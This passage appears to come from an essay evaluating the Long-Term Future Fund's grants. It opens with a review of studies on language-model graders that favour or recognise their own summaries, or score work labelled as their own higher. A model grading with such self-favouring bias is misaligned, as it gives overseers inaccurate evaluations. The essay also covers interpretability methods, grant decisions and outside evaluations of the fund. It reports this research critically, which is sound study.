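The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles from two collections. They then showed each model pairs of summaries, one its own and one by a person or another model, and asked which was better. Separately, they asked which one the model had written. They asked each question twice, with the summaries in the opposite order the second time, because the order could affect the answer. Llama 2 reversed its preference 89% of the time when the order changed, and GPT-4 did so 25% of the time.

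GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% after further training on 500 articles. Among the versions trained in different ways, those that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly.

GPT-4 was far worse at recognizing its own summaries when it had no second summary to compare. On average, it gave a 3.9% probability that it had written its own summaries and a 19.5% probability that it had written Llama 2's. Its success with pairs may therefore reflect a narrower ability than self-recognition.

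A model might also prefer its own summaries because they are better. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in the April version of their paper, and they added 900 comparisons by human judges to the final version, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference. The judges preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63%, but GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was considerably stronger.

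Later research has found another explanation for much of the effect. A grader that cannot tell which of two summaries is worse will pick its own bad summary about half the time, which looks like favouritism. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested for this by replacing the grader's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model. If the grader picks the replacement just as often, it is not favouring its own work.

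They repeated four earlier studies this way, and grader uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent bias. On the news summaries from Panickssery's study, the effect reversed. In one collection, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summary 49% of the time and another model's about 67% of the time. That comparison used only 59 cases, and GPT-5 judged which summaries were inferior, but the other three comparisons on these summaries went in the same direction. On a test of general knowledge, however, the largest Qwen model still favoured its own wrong answers by 19 percentage points.

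This correction came partly from Apart Research, another LTFF grantee. Five of the six authors list Apart as an affiliation, and its fellowship helped fund the work. So Apart was still training researchers two years after its grant, though nothing connects the LTFF's money to this paper.

Later evidence supports the link between recognition and preference more than it supports the original measurements. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models grading with detailed checklists still favoured their own output, and more strongly when they recognised it.

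Being told who wrote something may matter even more. In one of Panickssery's experiments, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference when the researchers swapped the authorship labels, though only in one of the two collections. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, so there was no writing style to recognise.

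When the graders did not know who had made a selection, their overall preference for their own disappeared after the researchers adjusted for quality and excluded two graders that gave nearly everything the same scores. But all ten gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own than to selections labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. The difference averaged about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

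## How the managers judged seven grants, and what outsiders found

Zhang and colleagues give the managers' arguments and doubts about the seven highlighted grants, and some results for most of them. The seven grants total $360,085, about 7% of what the fund paid out.

If only one in ten of the fund's 141 grants had gone well, Zhang would still have had 14 successes to choose from, so readers cannot tell from the seven write-ups how often the managers chose well. The write-ups are better evidence of how the managers reasoned. Zhang is fairly candid about that reasoning, and six of the seven include an argument against the grant or a doubt about its results.

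### A degree, an experiment and a video channel

Gabriel Mukobi received $40,680 for nine months of a master's degree in computer science at Stanford. Some managers doubted his research plans and were unsure about paying for master's degrees in general. They compared him with MATS graduates near the funding bar and judged him better than the median graduate at finding his own direction, though he would have less mentoring. He produced several publications, and four of the six PhD programmes he applied to accepted him. He finished early and did not need the whole grant. A student this strong might have done much of this without the grant, but he said the money let him study instead of taking part-time jobs.

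Joshua Clymer's $1,500 grant paid for computing time to test whether a model that learns to follow instructions on easy tasks will also follow them on hard ones. His method, "sandwiching", trains a model on data from a non-expert who cannot judge its work, and then has an expert judge it. This imitates a future in which people must supervise systems that know more than they do. Clymer's discouraging but useful finding was that reward models did not naturally learn to judge whether an answer followed the instructions, and instead favoured answers that resembled internet text.

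Robert Miles received $121,575 for a year of YouTube videos and other outreach on AI safety. His videos typically drew 100,000 to 200,000 views, and Zhang understood that many researchers liked how he presented their ideas. But Miles had gone about a year without a new video before releasing a long one. Zhang thought his other work, such as advising researchers and building a large online FAQ, was less valuable than the videos. The principal investigator still rated that work well above the fund's marginal grants. Much of it was private, which makes both views hard to check.

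### Logan Smith and sparse autoencoders

The fund had been paying Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years. The stated purpose of the highlighted grant was to build language-model tools for alignment researchers, but the results Zhang praises are in mechanistic interpretability. Smith and several others, including Hoagy Cunningham, another LTFF grantee, had used sparse autoencoders to find readable features inside language models.

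A language model represents a piece of text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. Reading these numbers one at a time is rarely helpful, because the same number may respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that the model handles more concepts than it has numbers, so each concept is a pattern across many numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to recover those patterns:

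1. It takes a list of activations, x, with perhaps 512 numbers, and turns it into a longer list of features, f, with perhaps 2,048. No feature can be below zero.
2. It uses the features to rebuild the original list as well as it can. The rebuilt list is x̂.
3. Training adjusts the network to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σfᵢ.

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second grows with the total strength of the features, so the network learns to describe each list of activations with only a few features. A sentence from a French contract might activate one feature for French and another for legal language, while nearly all the others stay at zero. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most. They can also strengthen it and see how the model's behavior changes. In 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model that kept bringing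 up the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had strengthened a single feature.

Zhang considered the work on sparse autoencoders, by independent researchers and Anthropic, among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior figure in technical AI safety who had seen a draft strongly disagreed about the independent work. Both groups had published at around the same time, but in this person's view only Anthropic had provided enough evidence for other researchers to build on. Zhang found the argument plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing, and admitted to lacking the expertise to settle it. Zhang later told a reader who asked that the critic did not work at Anthropic.

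If the critic was right, the independent paper added little, since the field would soon have had Anthropic's result. The stipends could still have been worthwhile as training. Zhang believed Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had paid to work on sparse autoencoders.

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler technique at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and the team made further research on them a lower priority. Anthropic was more optimistic, and in the same month it used a closely related method to trace how one of its Claude models reached particular answers. DeepMind's result makes Zhang's praise for the whole line of research look somewhat premature, though neither result settles whose work mattered more in 2023.

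### A divided vote

Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED) received $99,330 to maintain websites and other services for people interested in AI safety. It had built or helped run about 15 projects, including a map of the field and an introductory site. The grant included $66,000 for stipends, enough for one full-time and one quarter-time post.

The principal investigator strongly supported the grant to AED. Two other managers studied it in detail and were not convinced it met the bar. Habryka was not especially enthusiastic about any single project, but had heard of many people benefiting from AED's help. He thought good infrastructure often consists of small services that are hard to point to, such as helping to moderate Miles's online community. The doubters thought AED was spreading itself too thin. They also worried that newcomers who discovered the field through mediocre websites might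 think less of it. The grant passed on a vote, and Zhang and colleagues report no results from it.

Zhang uses the case to explain why the fund generally leans towards a grant when one manager is very excited and the others are more neutral. The fund practises hits-based giving, which accepts many failures for the sake of a few great successes. Favouring proposals that everyone mildly likes could mean funding safe, unimportant work and missing unusual proposals whose great potential only one person understands.

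The one manager who is excited about a proposal may be wrong. With hundreds of applications and several managers, somebody will be excited about a bad proposal fairly often. How much this matters depends on the numbers, as an invented example can show. Suppose one application in a hundred is a hit worth 100 units of good, and the rest are worth 1 each. Each manager independently gets excited about half of the hits, but also about some of the ordinary proposals. The alternative is a safe grant that everyone agrees is worth 3.

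| How often a manager gets excited about an ordinary proposal | Expected value if nobody else has looked | Expected value if two others have looked and are neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 10.1 | 3.7 |
| 25% of the time | 3.0 | 1.9 |

In the best case, the excited manager is wrong roughly nine times in ten and the grant is still worth, on average, three times as much as the safe one. But if two equally capable colleagues have looked at the proposal and are neutral, most of that advantage disappears, because at least one of them would probably have recognised a hit. If the excited manager is less careful, the safe grant is better. The policy therefore makes most sense when the neutral managers lack the knowledge to judge a proposal, and least when they have studied it closely.

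AED was closer to the second situation. It was also an odd candidate for a hit, since Habryka's case for it was that it helped many people in small ways. The doubters also thought the websites might do harm, and hits-based giving works best when the worst outcome is wasted money. Discussing how hard it was to hire managers, Parikh wrote that quite a few grants seem marginal to some managers but harmful to others, particularly more experienced ones.

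The fund has not published a comparison of the results of grants its managers disagreed about and grants they agreed on, which could have tested the policy.

### Steering a model, and speeding up AI

Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid received $40,000 to turn finished research, already published as blog posts, into academic papers with the help of outside writers. The research was on activation addition, a way to change a model's behaviour without retraining it.

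To make a model more affectionate, for example, a researcher runs it once on the word "Love" and once on "Hate" and records the activations at the same layer each time. The difference between them is a steering vector:

v = h(Love) − h(Hate).

When the model later answers another prompt, the researcher adds a multiple of this vector to its activations at that layer, so that h becomes h + c·v, where c sets the strength of the change. A small c may do nothing, and a very large one produces nonsense. In between, the model's answers become warmer, even though its weights are unchanged. If the method works, it also suggests that the direction v in the model's activations has something to do with affection.

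The managers thought the research was good and that academic criticism would make the field more rigorous. They also hoped to find a cheap way to turn blog posts into papers without taking much of senior researchers' time. The grant's purpose was publication, and it partly succeeded. By June 2024 there were two preprints, but to Zhang's knowledge no conference or journal had published either.

The managers worried mainly about a capabilities externality, meaning that safety research can also make AI systems more powerful or more profitable. For example, a model sells more easily when it is easier to steer. Zhang pointed out that reinforcement learning from human feedback also has this effect. Zhang guessed that the fund had made the right decision, but said the managers often found such cases hard to reason about.

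The reader who withheld $300,000 to $400,000 over this worry suspected that AI safety was in practice a front for funding more powerful AI, and noted that several people in the fund's appeal had ties to Anthropic. The reader did not expect to be persuaded but thought other donors might like reassurance that their money would not do harm. Several managers replied, and Zhang and colleagues summarise that they could not give "strong assurances". Zhang thought the managers who replied were more pessimistic than the fund's median.

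Zhang offered some arguments that supported the sceptics. The managers were on average more hopeful than readers of LessWrong, the forum hosting the discussion, about safety methods for current kinds of AI, which are the ones most likely to have commercial uses. Some grantees also went on to work at AI companies, and Zhang had mentioned such hiring as a point in favour of the sparse autoencoder researchers' work.

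Others in the discussion thought the danger was overstated. One guessed that research intended to make AI more capable does so about ten times as effectively as research that does it by accident. A $40,000 safety grant would then speed up AI about as much as $4,000 spent on making it more capable, which is trivial beside what companies spend. Another thought that a shortage of LTFF money probably sent more researchers to Anthropic, because almost nobody else paid for independent work.

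However, the ten-to-one estimate is for typical research, and the fund was looking for exceptional research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback had an enormous commercial effect, far more than one-tenth of an ordinary project's. A fund that hopes for a few very large successes should expect the side effects to be very large sometimes too.

### The anonymous biosecurity grant

The smallest highlighted grant after Clymer's was $17,000 to an unnamed researcher studying the security of new biotechnology. The applicant had asked for a year's stipend, found most of the money elsewhere while the fund was deciding, and then asked only for the rest.

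Zhang was the principal investigator and relied on advisers more than was comfortable. An academic in the field gave a frank opinion, and a biosecurity researcher outside academia checked it. Both liked the approach and the applicant, who knew biosecurity and had an unusually strong instinct for security. Zhang also thought private funding suited the work because academics are under pressure to publish. The work carried real risks even if done well, and Zhang again had to trust the advisers' view that it was worth doing.

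Zhang thought this might have been the fund's best biosecurity grant of the year, or at least among the top three. That ranking is less impressive than it sounds, because six of the eight biosecurity grants the fund published for the period were for less than $6,000 each.

The episode made Zhang slightly more sceptical of anonymous grants. The fund had introduced anonymity for people with sensitive personal reasons and, less often, for research that would be dangerous to publicise. Zhang suspected that some grantees now asked for it because being funded publicly can be annoying, which is understandable individually but leaves everyone else with less information. At least one other manager disagreed. A commenter on Bergal's reflections argued that anonymous grants were especially unsuitable for the LTFF because it raised money from the public, so anonymity withheld information from its own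 donors.

Zhang put the anonymous share at about 10% of grants. The payout report's totals imply about 18%, or 27% if the grants it does not describe are included.

### Overstretched managers and familiar applicants

As chair, Bergal felt that she was "half-heartedly managing a small team". She thought the fund had become much less reliable, and took a fair share of the blame. Hiring did not easily solve the problem, because when she did not fully trust a new manager's summary of an application, she felt she had to read the whole application herself.

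Bergal had no particular reason to think that the quality of the grants had declined, and her best guess was that the fund did a lot of good. She considered its earlier support for Miles a great grant. Like Zhang, she was an experienced judge, and she reached the same view, though she was hardly an outsider.

A former manager who commented on Bergal's post was more critical. This person wrote that managers had so little time that they relied on their own networks and other people's impressions, which made known applicants much more likely to get money. In the commenter's view, the fund found it easy to support people from the effective altruism and rationality communities but was likely to miss promising people outside them. It also struggled to assess ambitious new organisations, which take longer to evaluate. The former manager had left for lack of time and stayed away partly because of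 doubts about moving money within existing social circles with little supervision.

The highlighted grants fit this description. The fund had already supported Smith and Miles. Mukobi had led Stanford's AI alignment group, Clymer had worked on building the field, and Thiergart and MacDiarmid's research was already on LessWrong. Zhang counts the biosecurity researcher's good connections in the grant's favour.

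But a sensible funder would also favour people who had done good work before. An earlier outside evaluation covered about two dozen LTFF grants, and someone involved in it had the impression that grantees who had already produced something valuable, as distinct from merely having prestige, went on to produce more, while the others did less well. Distinguishing favouritism from good judgement would require comparing the results of familiar and unfamiliar applicants who looked equally strong on paper, and the fund has not published the data for that.

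A dispute over an earlier $100,000 grant for a video game also raised the question of how closely the managers looked at each application. A critic argued that donors expected analysis as rigorous as that of GiveWell, which recommends charities in global health. Zhang, who had not been the principal investigator and did not recall voting on the grant, replied that the fund did not work to that standard and apologised for any impression that it did. The average LTFF grant was about $40,000, against more than $5 million for GiveWell, and Zhang guessed that the difference in effort was even greater. There are also no randomised trials of ways to prevent human extinction. Zhang saw the fund's grants as seed money for projects that were unlikely to succeed but potentially very important, and that larger funders could take over if they worked.

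This is a reasonable defence of limited scrutiny for small grants, but it is weaker for a grant two and a half times the average size. It also gives donors a good reason to want follow-up, because a seed funder learns which of its guesses were right only by checking on them later. In 2023 the Linch appeal mentioned plans for outside investigators to review past grants, but the payout report the following June gave no results from any such reviews.

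### Giving What We Can's evaluation

Giving What We Can evaluated the fund as a whole in 2023. Its researchers began with a general list of questions, asked the fund for information, and picked the questions that would decide whether they could rely on the fund's choices. They showed these questions to the fund, then investigated until they felt able to justify a decision.

They concluded that the LTFF had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and plenty of room for more money. They found no clearly better option for donors who wanted to reduce global catastrophic risks. But they thought the fund should record more and better reasoning and answer applicants faster. Like Bergal, they traced these problems mainly to the growth in applications. They gave the fund their top rating and split the budget of their own new Risks and Resilience Fund equally between the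 LTFF and a fund run by Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors.

Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, compared Longview's fund with the LTFF. Longview made fewer and larger grants, spent more time on each, and had less room to improve its process. The LTFF published less information, but what it published was more even-handed. Its grants were also more likely to go to projects that nobody else would have funded. Townsend had suspected that some of the LTFF's small grants were more cost-effective than Longview's typical grant, but gave up this view after evaluating both funds.

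The top rating is weaker evidence than it may seem. In Giving What We Can's *AMA* (2023), a public question-and-answer session, the researchers explained that an evaluator could have the best recommendations available even if its work did not particularly impress them. They had considered few alternatives. Townsend also acknowledged that the team lacked deep expertise in catastrophic risks, a field where experts often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm. The team was not fully independent, because Giving What We Can and EA Funds were both projects of Effective Ventures at the time. When it announced the results, Giving What We Can called the limitations substantial but noted that no one had independently evaluated such funds before.

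The fund's old rating cannot be used to recommend the Transformative AI Fund, which has a different team and a somewhat different scope, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. The old fund is closing, and so is Longview's. Donations to the Risks and Resilience Fund before October 2026 will still go to these two funds, each of which plans a last round of grants late in the year. Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements about an evaluation in 2026, and only one, a Longview fund for nuclear weapons policy, was ready. The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to an evaluation in early 2027, when it should have made enough grants to judge.
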